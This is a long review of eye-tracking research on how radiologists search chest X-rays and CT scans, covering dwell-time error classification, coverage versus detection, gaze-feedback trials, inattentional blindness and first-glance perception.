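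Dwell time is more ambiguous than gaze pattern. Brunyé and colleagues note that a long fixation may reflect successful recognition or the uncertainty that precedes a mistaken one. Van De Luecht and Reed write that researchers generally take longer dwell to mean less confidence, but in a 2004 study by Manning and colleagues, radiologists gave higher confidence ratings to the spots they had looked at longer.

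Long looks don't necessarily mean that the nodule was hard to see, either. The 2004 study calculated an index of conspicuousness from each nodule's size, contrast and edge sharpness, and from the noise around it, and missed and detected nodules scored about the same. Visibility may have had little to do with the misses, or the index may have been a poor measure of visibility, which the researchers accept is possible. Human ratings of visibility worked better for Carmody and colleagues. Viewers who looked straight at a nodule for 480 milliseconds still missed about half of those that other radiologists had rated least visible.

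In any individual case, the reader's mind may have wandered. A reader who looks at a nodule for two seconds while thinking about the next patient has the same dwell time as one who spends those two seconds thinking carefully about the nodule. Attention can also fail during a short look, as when radiologists looked at a gorilla inserted into a lung scan and did not notice it. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, describe another such failure, the attentional blink. People who have just looked at one target are more likely to miss a second if their eyes reach it 200 to 500 milliseconds later, apparently because they are still processing the first. The rule would count a miss during such a brief look as a recognition error, although the same person might have recognised the target easily a second later.

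Brunyé and colleagues suggest combining gaze with other evidence, such as asking readers to say or type what they recognise. Researchers can also show readers the places where they looked for a long time and ask them to reconsider. If long looks reflect doubt, this should help readers correct some misses. In one such experiment on chest X-rays, researchers circled every place that readers had looked at for more than a second, and Van De Luecht and Reed report that performance improved by 16 percent. This supports the idea that many long-viewed misses are mistakes of judgment that readers can correct, though it does not show what a reader was thinking during any particular look.

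### Beyond chest X-rays

The mix of errors looks different on CT. Drew, Võ and colleagues applied the rule to the 24 radiologists whose coverage averaged 69 percent. Among scanners, who look across whole slices, 45 percent of misses were search errors and 23 percent were recognition errors. Among drillers, who scroll through one quadrant of the lung at a time, the figures were 32 and 39 percent. Decision errors made up the remaining misses, about 30 percent in both groups, compared with 45 percent in the 1978 study of X-rays. Van De Luecht and Reed give the share of search errors as 60 percent for scanners and 30 percent for drillers, which does not match the original figures.

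The drillers' higher share of recognition errors is partly arithmetic, since the three error shares must add up to 100 percent. But the difference persists when search errors are left out. Drillers spent less than a second on 57 percent of the missed nodules that came within their field of view, and scanners on 42 percent, a difference that fast scrolling would produce.

Williams and Drew suggest that CT makes an abnormality easier to identify once the reader has located it, because structures no longer overlap as they do on an X-ray. This would reduce decision errors. The cut-off may also explain part of the drop, because one second is longer than the 600 milliseconds used in 1978 and is hard to reach while scrolling. If a small nodule appears on five slices and the reader scrolls at ten slices a second, each pass shows it for half a second, so the reader must pass it twice to reach the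 cut-off. A reader who saw the nodule on the first pass and mistook it for a blood vessel would have made a decision error in the ordinary sense, but it would count as a recognition error under the cut-off.

The mix of error types also varies with the task. Williams and Drew describe a study of virtual colonoscopy, in which the reader watches a computer-generated flight through the colon. Most misses in that study were recognition errors, and almost none were search errors. In breast tomosynthesis, which produces a stack of X-ray slices of the breast, missed tiny calcium deposits were evenly divided between search and recognition errors, while missed masses were mainly recognition errors.

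These studies applied dwell-time rules to new kinds of images, but that does not validate a particular cut-off for those images. Validation would require independent evidence that readers recognised what they viewed for longer than the cut-off and failed to recognise what they viewed for less. The closest support is from mammography, where a dwell time of one second was associated with detecting real lesions. However, when six trainees and fellows reread mammograms with the long-viewed regions highlighted, their detection of cancers improved by 12 percent, which was not statistically significant. Adamo and colleagues warn that a single cut-off may misclassify errors because some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. In *Eye-tracking to find missed Lung Nodules*, a project summary on the US National Cancer Institute's CDAS site, the psychologist Gregory DiGirolamo calls the threshold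 for conscious recognition "arbitrary".

Research suggests that even very short looks contain information. DiGirolamo, Sorcini and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Conscious Detection of "Missed" Lung Nodules by Radiologists*, tracked the eyes of six experienced radiologists and six people with no medical training as they viewed 18 chest CT scans. Nine of the scans contained a total of 16 nodules, and the radiologists missed 59 percent of them on average. They looked at the missed nodules for an average of 228 milliseconds, compared with 175 milliseconds for the same locations on normal scans. Their pupils, which widen with mental effort and arousal as well as in dim light, were also about 7 percent larger in area when they looked at the missed nodules. The untrained group showed no statistically significant difference in either measure.

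DiGirolamo and colleagues conclude that the radiologists detected the nodules unconsciously, and that this ability comes from training. The dwell-time result is hard to dismiss as chance (*p* = 0.005), and it suggests that radiologists respond in some way to nodules they don't report. But failing to report a nodule doesn't show that a radiologist was unconscious of it. They may have noticed a bright dot, taken it for a blood vessel and moved on within a quarter of a second.

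The evidence that training is responsible is weaker. The untrained group also looked slightly longer at missed nodules (197 milliseconds against 180), and with six people, a real difference of that size could easily fail to reach significance. Their pupil measurements were very noisy. Their average pupil area was 17 percent smaller at the nodules than at normal tissue. This gap was larger than the radiologists' and in the opposite direction, but it was not significant.

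The results also show that a one-second cut-off suits this task poorly. The radiologists' gaze on missed nodules averaged 228 milliseconds, so no more than about a quarter of the misses could have received a full second. The rule would classify nearly all the others as search or recognition errors. It would treat a nodule that held the gaze slightly longer than normal tissue did the same as one that had no effect on the reader.

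### Which misses leave a gap in the gaze record

When a reviewer approves an AI-drafted report that overlooks a nodule, only a search error leaves a gap in the gaze record. After a recognition or decision error, the record shows that the reviewer looked at the nodule, as it would after a proper check. An alarm for unviewed tissue could have caught at most 30 percent of the misses in the 1978 study, 32 to 45 percent of those by Drew's radiologists, and none of those by the four radiologists Manning's group tracked in 2004. Most gaps are also harmless, since Drew's radiologists left an average of 31 percent of the lung uncovered and most of that tissue contained no nodule.

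An alarm for long looks could catch some decision errors, but it would also go off when a reader looks carefully at a healthy place. Manning and colleagues suggested in 2006 telling readers that a feature that holds their attention for more than two seconds is "probably not innocent". Whether this is true depends on how many healthy places the reader inspects. Suppose a radiologist misses 10 nodules and correctly dismisses 200 healthy places, and the dwell times match those in that study. An alarm set at one second would flag 5 of the missed nodules and about 40 healthy places, while one set at two seconds would flag 2 missed nodules and about 10 healthy places. At three seconds it would flag only one missed nodule and no healthy places, because no radiologist in the study looked at a healthy place for that long before correctly dismissing it.

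## Do readers who cover more of an image find more?

Readers who cover more of the lung on CT tend to find more nodules, but researchers have found no such relationship on chest X-rays, where radiologists cover less of the image than students do. Most attempts to make people search more of an image have not helped them find more.

### Coverage and detection on lung CT

In Rubin's study of 13 radiologists, those who covered more of the lung tended to find more of the 157 artificial nodules, with a correlation of 0.62. Squaring the correlation shows that a linear relationship with coverage accounts for about 38 percent of the variation in detection between these radiologists. With only 13 readers, the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.1 to 0.87, so the true share could be as low as 1 percent or as high as 76 percent.

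The radiologists also differed widely in the proportion of covered nodules they reported. One reported 47 of 100, and another reported 103 of 124. If the first radiologist had covered all 157 nodules and reported the same proportion, the total would have risen from 47 to about 74. It would have risen to 83 if the first radiologist had covered the same 100 nodules but recognised them as well as the second did.

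Finding nodules may also increase coverage. The radiologists covered 26.7 percent of the lung on average. Rubin placed the nodules at random, so if the nodules had not affected where the radiologists looked, their gaze would have covered about the same share of the nodules. Yet every radiologist's gaze came close to at least 86 of the 157 nodules, or 55 percent. The radiologists probably noticed many nodules in their peripheral vision and then looked straight at them, and each of those looks could add to their coverage. Radiologists who are good at spotting nodules in peripheral vision would then have higher coverage partly because they found more nodules.

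Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021) found a similar result to Rubin's in a larger study, *Characteristics of expert search behavior in volumetric medical image interpretation*. They tracked the gaze and scrolling of 50 radiologists who searched chest CT scans for nodules, and greater coverage strongly predicted higher accuracy. The radiologists' experience ranged widely but was unrelated to their coverage, so experience is unlikely to explain the result. Other differences could still explain it. For example, a conscientious radiologist might both search more of the lung and think harder about each doubtful spot.

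### Drillers and scanners

How a radiologist moves through the slices affects coverage. In the 2013 study by Drew, Võ and colleagues, the drillers, who scrolled quickly, covered an average of 72 percent of the lung and found 60 percent of the nodules, while the scanners covered 55 percent and found 48 percent. The overall average coverage of 69 percent implies that only four or five of the 24 radiologists were scanners, so the scanners' averages are unreliable.

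Combining these detection rates with the types of miss shows roughly how much coverage contributed. Drillers missed 40 percent of the nodules, and 32 percent of those misses were search errors, so about 13 percent of all nodules never came within their assumed field of view. For scanners the figure was about 23 percent. Drillers reported about 69 percent of the nodules that came within their assumed field of view, and scanners reported about 63 percent. Drillers therefore did better both because more nodules came into view and because they recognised more of those that did.

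By the same arithmetic, if the unviewed nodules had been as easy to recognise as the others, covering the whole lung would have raised detection from 60 to 69 percent for drillers and from 48 to 63 percent for scanners. The real gain would probably have been smaller, because nodules that never attracted a reader's gaze are likely to be fainter.

Practice may also have contributed to the drillers' lead. Van De Luecht and Reed report that the drillers read about 45 chest CT scans a week, compared with 20 for the scanners. In their review, Williams and Drew note that the two groups had similar years of experience, but that the sample was too small to separate the effects of strategy and experience. The study of 50 radiologists provides better evidence on this point, since Williams and colleagues found that drilling was associated with better accuracy even after they controlled for experience.

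Drilling could also help in ways unrelated to coverage. Williams and Drew cite evidence that drillers make better use of motion, such as nodules popping in and out of view, whereas scanners look mostly at features that stand out within a single slice. If motion makes nodules easier to find, a scanner who covered as much lung as a driller would still find fewer of them.

The advantage of drilling does not extend to every kind of imaging. Williams and Drew describe a study of abdominal and pelvic CT in which radiologists who drilled were no more accurate than those who scanned. A study of breast tomosynthesis found only drillers, so it could not compare the two strategies.

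A long search does not guarantee high coverage. In the 2013 study, radiologists who stopped before the three-minute limit had covered more of the lung than those who used the full time.

### Chest X-rays

van der Gijp, Ravesloot and colleagues (2016), in *How visual search relates to visual diagnostic performance*, reviewed 22 articles on eye tracking in medical imaging. In two studies of chest X-rays, more expert readers covered less of the image. In two studies of chest CT, which were Rubin's and the 2013 study of drillers and scanners, readers with higher coverage performed better. These findings are not exact opposites, because the X-ray studies related coverage to expertise and the CT studies related it to performance. Experts could cover less than students even if, among equally experienced readers, those who covered more found more.

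*Systematic viewing in radiology* (Kok, Jarodzka and colleagues, 2015), one of the two X-ray studies, also tested performance. It divided each X-ray into a grid of 49 cells and measured coverage as the share of cells in which a person's gaze paused at least once. On average, nine radiologists covered 50 percent of the cells, ten trainee radiologists 58 percent and eleven medical students 63 percent. The radiologists took 18 seconds per image and judged 91 percent of the images correctly, while the students took 40 seconds and judged 75 percent correctly. Among people at the same level of training, coverage and accuracy were unrelated (*r* = −0.06).

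However, all five X-rays in this analysis were normal, so the only possible mistake was to report an abnormality that wasn't there. Searching more of a normal image gives a reader more chances to make that mistake. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether covering more helps readers find disease. A second experiment by the same team used abnormal images, and again coverage was not significantly related to the share of abnormalities that people found (*r* = 0.13).

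Experts can cover less of an X-ray because their first impression of the whole image helps them decide where to look. Williams and Drew report that viewers look at about a third of lung cancers within the first second. A person makes about three fixations in that time. If these landed at random and each covered a disc 5 degrees across, they would cover only 14 percent of an image 20 degrees square. In the first ten seconds, people also cover an image no faster than random scanning would, so faster coverage does not explain why they look at cancers so early.

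### Teaching people to search more

If low coverage causes misses, training that raises coverage should raise detection. Radiology textbooks make a similar assumption when they advise students to check the parts of a chest X-ray in a fixed order. In their second experiment, Kok and colleagues randomly assigned 75 medical students to one of three half-hour video lessons. One lesson taught a fixed order: windpipe, the roots of the lungs, the lining and diaphragm, heart, lungs, then soft tissue and bone. Another taught students to divide the image mentally into nine segments and inspect every one. The third taught them to look at whatever caught their attention. The students then practised on five images and searched 22 new ones, which contained 54 abnormalities.

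Students who had learned to inspect every segment covered 67 percent of the grid and found 39 percent of the 54 abnormalities. Those who followed their attention covered 60 percent and found 47 percent. The students who inspected every segment therefore looked at three more cells of each image but found about four fewer abnormalities. Students who had learned a fixed order covered 65 percent and found 45 percent, and neither figure differed significantly from those of the students who followed their attention.

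Kok and colleagues suggest that the nine segments distracted students from the anatomy, because the lines between them cut across organs. The students were also beginners, who often look at an abnormality without recognising it, so looking at more abnormalities may not have helped them much. The training was only half an hour of video, and the students did not always follow the method it taught. The trial therefore doesn't rule out that months of practice would help, but it shows that detection can fall while coverage rises modestly.

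Some evidence suggests that experienced readers do no better with an imposed search order. Kok and colleagues cite research by Kevin Berbaum's group in which radiologists performed worse with a systematic checklist, possibly because it interfered with their established way of searching.

### Showing people what they have not searched

An eye tracker can also show people which areas they have missed. This seems promising because people are poor at remembering where they have looked. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* (Drew and Williams, 2017) cites an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then marked where they thought they had looked. They were no better at this than at guessing where someone else had looked.

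Drew and Williams tested such feedback in six experiments with 109 people. Participants searched for a small, faint shape in an outdoor photograph or, in one experiment, in an artificial texture resembling a mammogram. In the first three experiments, they could hold down a key to tint either the regions they had viewed or those they had not. In the fourth, a grey layer covered the picture and faded wherever they looked. The layer made the search much slower but no more accurate. In the last two, participants gave an answer, saw the 10 of 24 regions they had viewed least, and could then change it.

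Only the fifth experiment showed a benefit. Participants found 80 percent of the targets with feedback and 71 percent without. But the target was in one of the highlighted regions on only about 8 percent of the trials with a target, and participants found it on 46 percent of those. Even if the feedback led to all of these finds, they would account for less than 4 of the 9 percentage points. The sixth experiment repeated the fifth with targets on half the trials instead of a quarter, and the benefit disappeared. Drew and Williams conclude that the earlier result was probably due to chance.

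The 8 percent figure also suggests why the feedback failed. The highlighted regions made up 42 percent of the picture, so they would have contained the target far more often if where people looked had been unrelated to where it was. Only about a fifth of the missed targets were in those regions. The rest were in places that people had already viewed for longer, so a reminder to look elsewhere could not help people find them.

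Peltier and Becker (2017) had more mixed results with 369 students in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*. In three experiments, students searched crowded *Where's Waldo?* cartoons for one small figure, and in a fourth they looked for a letter T among Ls. The target was present on one trial in ten. The last column of the table shows how long students searched before correctly answering that there was no target.

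| Feedback | Task | Targets found, without → with feedback | Search time when no target, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey layer lifts where the gaze lands | Cartoon | 65% → 76% | 31 → 38 s |
| Grey layer covers places already viewed | Cartoon | 66% → 53% | 30 → 19 s |
| Grey layer lifts automatically, one place at a time | Cartoon | 71% → 59% | 28 → 28 s |
| Grey layer covers places already viewed | Letters | 35% → 32% | 5.5 → 6.4 s |
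| Grey layer lifts where the gaze lands | Letters | 35% → 37% | 5.5 → 6.9 s |

In the first experiment, students who received feedback looked at more regions before giving up and found more targets. This is the clearest case in these trials of coverage and detection rising together, but the statistical evidence for it was weak, and the same method made little difference when the students searched for letters.

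The second experiment shows a drawback of directing people to new places. When a grey layer covered the regions that students had already viewed, they went back to a region only 13 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent without feedback. They also gave up sooner, which may explain part of the drop. Each region of a cartoon contains many figures, so one look was often not enough to find Waldo, but a coverage percentage doesn't count second looks.

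Similar feedback did not help medical students search chest X-rays. In *The effects of gaze-display feedback on medical students' self-monitoring and learning* (Kok, Niehorster and colleagues, 2024), 78 students practised finding nodules on 16 X-rays. After each image, a third of the students saw the areas they had looked at for at least a tenth of a second, a third saw only the areas they had looked at for at least a second, and a third saw no gaze data. All of them then took a test on 10 images without feedback. Neither kind of feedback led to a more complete search or a better score, and students who looked at more of each test image did not score higher.

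The feedback in the 2024 trial did not raise coverage, so the trial can't show what higher coverage would have done. It does show that people's opinion of such a tool is a poor guide to its value. Students who saw the areas they had searched reported using the feedback more than those who saw only the areas they had looked at for a long time, although it had not improved their results.

### Why CT stacks differ from flat images

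An X-ray shows the whole chest at once, so a nodule stays in view throughout the search and can attract attention before the reader has looked near it. On CT, each nodule appears on only a few slices. Williams and Drew cite Rubin's calculation that a nodule 4 to 10 mm across takes up 0.01 percent or less of the volume of a typical chest scan.

Suppose a scan has 300 slices, each 1 mm thick, and a reader searches it for three minutes. A 5 mm nodule is on the screen for about 3 seconds in total, and the reader's gaze has to be on roughly the right part of the slice during those seconds. A first glance is also less useful, because no single view shows the whole lung. Williams and colleagues consider this a likely reason experienced radiologists in their study did not cover less than others.

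The kinds of errors readers made also suggest that covering more of an image helps more in CT than in chest X-rays. Greater coverage can correct only search errors, and these made up a larger share of the misses in the CT study of drillers and scanners than in the 1978 and 2004 studies of chest X-rays.

The size of the target also matters. Williams and Drew describe a study by Miguel Lago and colleagues in which readers looked for signs of breast cancer in either a full stack of tomosynthesis slices or a single slice. Readers found masses equally well in both, but they found microcalcifications (tiny deposits of calcium) more often in the single slice. Lago and colleagues proposed that readers of a stack cover less of each image and rely more on peripheral vision. A mass is large enough to notice that way, but a microcalcification may not be. Low coverage is therefore likely to do more harm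 when targets are small, even if they are easy to see when looked at directly.

### Why the correlation does not set a minimum for a single scan

Rubin's correlation does not support requiring readers to cover, say, 60 percent of the lung on every CT scan. It compares readers' results over 40 scans and doesn't show what happens when the same reader covers more of one scan and less of another. The two relationships can differ, as an invented example shows.

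Reader A covers 75 percent of the lung on easy scans and finds 80 percent of the nodules. On hard scans, A covers 85 percent but finds only 60 percent. Reader B covers 45 percent on easy scans and finds 60 percent, and covers 55 percent on hard scans and finds 40 percent. If half the scans are hard, A covers more than B on average (80 percent against 50) and finds more (70 percent against 50). Yet each reader misses a larger share of nodules on the scans they cover more. A rule requiring at least 50 percent coverage would reject B's readings of easy scans and accept B's readings of hard ones, where B misses more.

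The correlation is also too weak for coverage to be a reliable way to judge individual readers. If coverage and detection both follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.62 means that in about 71 percent of pairs of radiologists, the one who covered more also found more. Predictions about a single scan would be less certain, because many scans contain only one nodule or none, and chance affects the result for one nodule much more than the total for 157.

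A reader can meet a 60 percent coverage minimum and still miss a nodule in the other 40 percent of the lung. The reader can also miss a nodule in the covered part, since even the drillers failed to report about three in ten of the nodules they viewed. A reader who found the only nodule after covering half the lung would fail the check.

A minimum coverage requirement would also change the behaviour it measures. The radiologists in the CT studies searched as they liked, so their coverage reflected their own judgment about where to look. Someone who has to reach a target can sweep their gaze over the remaining tissue without paying much attention to it. Time requirements have had a similar problem. Peltier and Becker describe an experiment in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues gave people "speeding tickets" for answering a search task too quickly. The participants took longer to answer but were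 no more accurate, possibly because they had already stopped searching and were only waiting to respond.

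## When does gaze fail to show what a person noticed?

People can look straight at something without noticing it, so a gaze record makes some readers seem more thorough than they were. A reader's eyes may also keep moving along the lines of a page after the reader has started thinking about something else. The record makes other readers seem less thorough than they were, because people can notice things without looking straight at them.

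### The gorilla in the lung scan

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something in plain view because attention is on another task. In the best-known demonstration, people watched a video and counted how often players in white shirts passed a ball. About half did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the scene.

In *The invisible gorilla strikes again* (2013), Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe tried the same idea on 24 experienced radiologists, asking them to search five chest CT scans for lung nodules. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, the scans had 100 to 500 slices and an average of ten nodules each. In the last scan, the researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla close to a real nodule. The gorilla was 48 times the size of an average nodule and faded in and out over five slices.

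Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not report the gorilla. The slices containing it were on their screens for an average of 5.8 seconds, and eye tracking showed that 12 of the 20 had looked directly at it. Drew, Võ and Wolfe gave the same task to 25 people with no medical training, who were worse at finding nodules and also all failed to report the gorilla.

Of the 20 people who missed the gorilla, 12 (60 percent) looked directly at it, but with so few people the share is uncertain (95 percent confidence interval from about 36 to 81 percent). The other eight may never have looked in the right place. But a coverage map would have marked the gorilla's location as searched for at least the 12 who looked at it.

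The gorilla was dark, whereas nodules appear bright on a lung scan, which may help explain how someone could look directly at the gorilla without noticing it. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding et al., 2024) describes experiments in which people tracked black shapes on a screen and ignored white ones. They noticed an unexpected dark grey shape more often than a light grey one. When they tracked the white shapes instead, the pattern reversed. People seem to filter what they see by how closely it resembles what they are looking for, and a large dark gorilla does not resemble a small bright nodule.

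### Surprises that matter to the patient

Finding a gorilla in a scan has no diagnostic value, so a radiologist who misses one may be searching efficiently by filtering out irrelevant shapes. The same radiologist might still notice an unexpected sign of disease.

In *The invisible breast cancer* (Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021), 50 radiologists, half of them still in training, marked lung nodules on a practice scan and six further scans. The last scan also showed swollen lymph nodes and a breast tumour 9.1 cm across, which was visible on 17 of the scan's 66 slices. Afterwards, 33 of the 50 (66 percent) said they had seen no sign of breast cancer, and 15 (30 percent) said they had seen no swollen lymph nodes.

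Another 30 radiologists viewed the same scan online and chose what they saw from a list that included both findings. Only one missed the tumour and three missed the lymph nodes. None of them reported either finding on a normal scan. The list told them what to look for, so these results show that the tumour was easy to see for someone who had it in mind.

These results show that relevant objects can go unnoticed too, but they are weaker evidence that people look at something without seeing it. The tumour lay outside the chest wall, where a reader searching the lungs has little reason to look. Radiologists who missed it looked at it for 0.5 seconds on average, compared with 2.3 seconds for those who reported it. The times varied so widely (the standard deviation among those who missed it was 1.4 seconds) that a few long looks probably account for much of the 0.5-second average. Many of the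 33 may hardly have looked at the tumour at all. Those who reported it may also have looked longer because they had noticed it.

How much of the image radiologists searched was a poor guide to whether they noticed the tumour. Those who reported it searched an average of 49 percent of the image, and those who missed it searched 44 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A study by Hults and colleagues comes closer to showing that people can look at a medically important sign without taking it in. Forty nursing students monitored a simulated patient who was going into shock from blood loss. Twenty-six of them failed to address the problem even though their gaze had rested on the relevant part of the simulation for at least 200 milliseconds. Some of these students may have read the numbers correctly without understanding them, which would be a failure of interpretation.

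Hults and colleagues also question whether the breast tumour was unexpected. Wu and Wolfe note that radiologists are trained to detect incidental findings, meaning abnormalities other than the one they were asked about, and may have strategies for finding them. If the radiologists were giving some attention to other diseases, they missed the tumour because their attention was divided among too many things. The explanation matters for theories of attention and for choosing a remedy, but it doesn't change the outcome for the patient whose tumour was missed.

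What readers are asked to find also matters outside artificial tasks. In one study that Hults and colleagues cite, neuroradiologists doing routine readings of MRI scans missed known lesions in 21 of 60 patients. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients.

But directing the eyes to an organ does not always help. In another experiment, radiologists and trainees read abdominal scans after being told that the patients were liver or kidney donors. They searched the relevant organ more thoroughly but did not find significantly more abnormalities there than in the other organ. Overall, they found 44 percent of the abnormalities.

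### Who is prone to it

There is only weak evidence that some people reliably notice the unexpected, so an organisation has little basis for choosing reviewers by this ability. In the breast tumour experiment, the radiologists who reported the tumour averaged 12.8 years of experience and found 60 percent of the lung nodules, while those who missed it averaged 12.1 years and found 58 percent. Specialists in chest imaging did no better than other radiologists.

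In the gorilla experiment, four radiologists and no untrained participants noticed the gorilla, which is sometimes taken as evidence that expertise helps. If training made no difference, the four who noticed would still all be radiologists about one time in twenty. A much larger survey found no sign of a benefit. Researchers showed 699 anaesthesiologists and trainees a chest X-ray with a gorilla's head hidden in the shadow of the heart, and 34 mentioned it, 7.2 percent of the trainees and 4.2 percent of the qualified anaesthesiologists. Some who saw the head may not have mentioned it, since the survey only invited comments on the case.

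Experience may help or hurt people's ability to notice things, depending on what it has taught them to watch. Experienced police officers were more likely than trainees to notice a gun on the dashboard during a simulated traffic stop. But when anaesthesiologists and medical students watched a video of an operation, 83 percent of the students and 42 percent of the anaesthesiologists noticed the patient's head move. Hults and colleagues suggest that students may filter out less because they are less sure what is relevant.

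General mental ability doesn't seem to matter much either. A meta-analysis of 74 samples, which Hults and colleagues cite, found little relationship between standard cognitive test scores and noticing unexpected objects. The demands of the task made a clearer difference in an experiment where 73 surgeons and surgical trainees watched a video of an operation with a swab visible at the edge of the scene. Of those who simply watched, 47 percent noticed the swab, compared with 8 percent of those who had to count the movements of two instruments. About 90 percent of both groups noticed a stray suture near the centre.

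Hults and colleagues therefore suggest adding a second review by someone with different expectations or a different goal, who would not be surprised by the problem. A second reviewer with the same instructions may well overlook the same things.

### People who say they noticed nothing

Most of these experiments count a person as having noticed something if they say "yes" when a researcher asks. This measure is also imperfect. Of the 17 radiologists who reported the breast tumour, two had just said they noticed no other medically relevant findings in the scan. They may have reported it because the question about breast cancer hinted at the answer.

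People can also say they noticed nothing when they did see something. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) reports five online experiments with about 25,000 participants in total. In the first, people judged which arm of a briefly shown cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared with the cross, to its left or right. About 29 percent of participants said they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers then told them there had been a line and asked which side it was on. Of these participants, 64 percent answered correctly, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. This is the result expected if about 27 percent of them knew the side and the rest guessed.

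People in these experiments were also cautious about saying "yes". In the fifth experiment, only 7 percent of those shown no extra object said they had noticed one, while 29 percent of those shown one said they had not. Some of the apparent blindness may therefore be reluctance to report a faint impression.

*Now or never* reports a different result for an object that moved across the screen for 1.5 or 5 seconds. People who said they had not noticed it chose its shape correctly 10 and 8 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent expected from guessing. The confidence intervals reach 17 and 14 percent, so these people may still have retained a little information about the object. That information would be little use to a patient, because a radiologist who denies seeing a tumour will not put it in the report.

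### Seeing without looking

Radiologists can detect some nodules without looking at them directly, as the experiment by Ebner and colleagues showed. People can also shift their attention to an object without moving their eyes, which psychologists call covert attention. Drivers do this when they watch the car ahead while keeping track of a cyclist beside them.

Laboratory tasks often depend on people attending to things they aren't looking at. In one task that Nartker and colleagues describe, participants kept their eyes on a blue square in the middle of the screen and counted how often other squares bounced off the edges. A gaze recording would show the same steady stare at the blue square whether a participant was counting carefully or had stopped counting. Attention can also move faster than the eyes, so a reader may consider and reject a place before their gaze could reach it.

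A person reading an X-ray may judge using peripheral vision that a region looks normal and never look at it directly. This is safer for ruling out a large pneumonia than a small nodule.

### What radiologists learn from a fifth of a second

Experienced readers can tell a surprising amount from one glance at a whole image. In *Informatics in radiology*, Drew, Evans and colleagues point out that radiologists judge chest X-rays better than chance after seeing them for a fifth of a second, which is time for at most one voluntary eye movement.

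In *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance*, Bilalić, Grottenthaler and colleagues (2022) compared 16 radiologists, who had each examined more than 10,000 X-rays, with 18 final-year medical students. Each person saw 48 chest X-rays for 500 milliseconds and a different 48 for 200 milliseconds. Half of the images in each set contained an abnormality, ranging from small areas of collapsed lung to tuberculosis and pneumonia. Half of each set was also shown upside down. After each image, participants said whether it was normal or abnormal.

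The students were guessing at both durations. The radiologists did better than chance even at 200 milliseconds. At 500 milliseconds, their sensitivity index (*d*′) for upright images was 1.5. This index measures how well someone separates two kinds of image, regardless of any general leaning towards "normal" or "abnormal". It is the difference between two proportions after converting each to a position on the normal curve:

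*d*′ = *z*(share of abnormal images called abnormal) − *z*(share of normal images called abnormal)

A value of zero means the reader is guessing. For a reader who favors neither answer, a value of 1.5 means judging about 77 percent of each kind of image correctly.

The radiologists were worse at judging upside-down images, and the extra 300 milliseconds did not help them. An inverted X-ray contains the same lesion with the same contrast, so their skill seems to depend on knowing how a normal chest is arranged. A second experiment supports this. A small star marked a spot, and the participants then said whether the X-ray contained a nodule there. Students now did better than chance, the radiologists' advantage over them was smaller, and turning the image upside down made no difference.

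All participants did the 500-millisecond trials first, so practice cannot explain why the radiologists did better on them. But each radiologist judged only 12 abnormal and 12 normal upright images at each duration, so the individual scores are rough.

The participants did not have to say where the abnormality was, and the radiologists rarely claimed to have spotted it directly. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence* distinguishes between first impressions that come from a particular place in the image, which can guide the eyes there, and those that come from the image's overall texture, which may not indicate a location.

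Evidence from mammography suggests that radiologists can sense an abnormality without locating it. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer*, showed 23 radiologists mammograms for half a second. Some of the mammograms had been reported as normal but came from women who were later diagnosed with cancer. The radiologists could sense abnormality even before there was any visible sign of the cancer. Dwell time on the abnormality is meaningless in such a case because there is no visible lesion around which to draw a region of interest.

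More time may not strengthen this impression. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* reports that experts performed similarly with half a second and with no time limit. Untrained people performed at chance in both conditions.

First impressions are also unreliable for individual images. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists rated the same mammograms on two occasions, each time after a half-second view. Researchers measured each radiologist's consistency with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings agree perfectly. Only 13 radiologists reached 0.6, the minimum standard for reliability, and none reached 0.75, the usual mark of good reliability. Radiologists agreed with one another even less, with a correlation of 0.31.

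### Why low coverage can mean skill

Experts can look at less of a chest X-ray than students because a first impression guides their search, and the same seems to be true of mammograms. Bilalić and colleagues cite research in which radiologists looked at two-thirds of the cancers in mammograms within the first second. *The Holistic Processing Account of Visual Expertise in Medical Image Perception* describes the best observers' gaze as going directly to the cancer.

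The calculation can also underestimate how much of an image an expert has searched, because it usually assumes the same useful field of view for everyone. Suppose an expert makes 20 random fixations on an image 20 degrees square and can detect the target within 3.5 degrees of each. A student makes 40 fixations but can detect it only within 1.5 degrees. The formula for random fixations gives an effective coverage of 85 percent for the expert and 51 percent for the student. An analyst who assumes a radius of 2.5 degrees for both would report 63 percent for the expert and 86 percent for the student.

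These fields are invented. The glance experiments show that experts extract information from an image without fixating on the abnormality, but they don't measure how far from the point of gaze an expert can detect a nodule.

A careless reader can cover as little of the image as a skilled one, though. A quick impression is also a poor basis for clearing a patient. At a *d*′ of 1.5, a reader who relied on the glance alone, with no bias toward calling images normal or abnormal, would miss about 23 percent of abnormal images and wrongly flag about 23 percent of normal ones. Low coverage by a skilled reader is reassuring only if separate evidence shows that this reader finds abnormalities.

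### Reading with the mind elsewhere

When readers' attention shifts from the text to unrelated thoughts, their eyes typically keep moving through the words, but they process the words less deeply and understand the text less well. *Eye-movement markers of mind wandering during reading* (Mézière, Hautala and colleagues, 2025) reports that this mind wandering takes up about 20 to 40 percent of reading time. Researchers usually detect it by interrupting people and asking whether they were thinking about the text.

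Mézière and colleagues combined 16 datasets to find out which eye movements change when readers' minds wander. Only two of the 11 measures they compared differed reliably. Readers whose minds were wandering skipped more words, an effect about as large as skipping 41 percent of words instead of 30 percent, and made fewer fixations on each word. Average fixation length, reading time, blinking and looking back at earlier words showed no reliable difference, although several of these measures had too few studies to rule one out.

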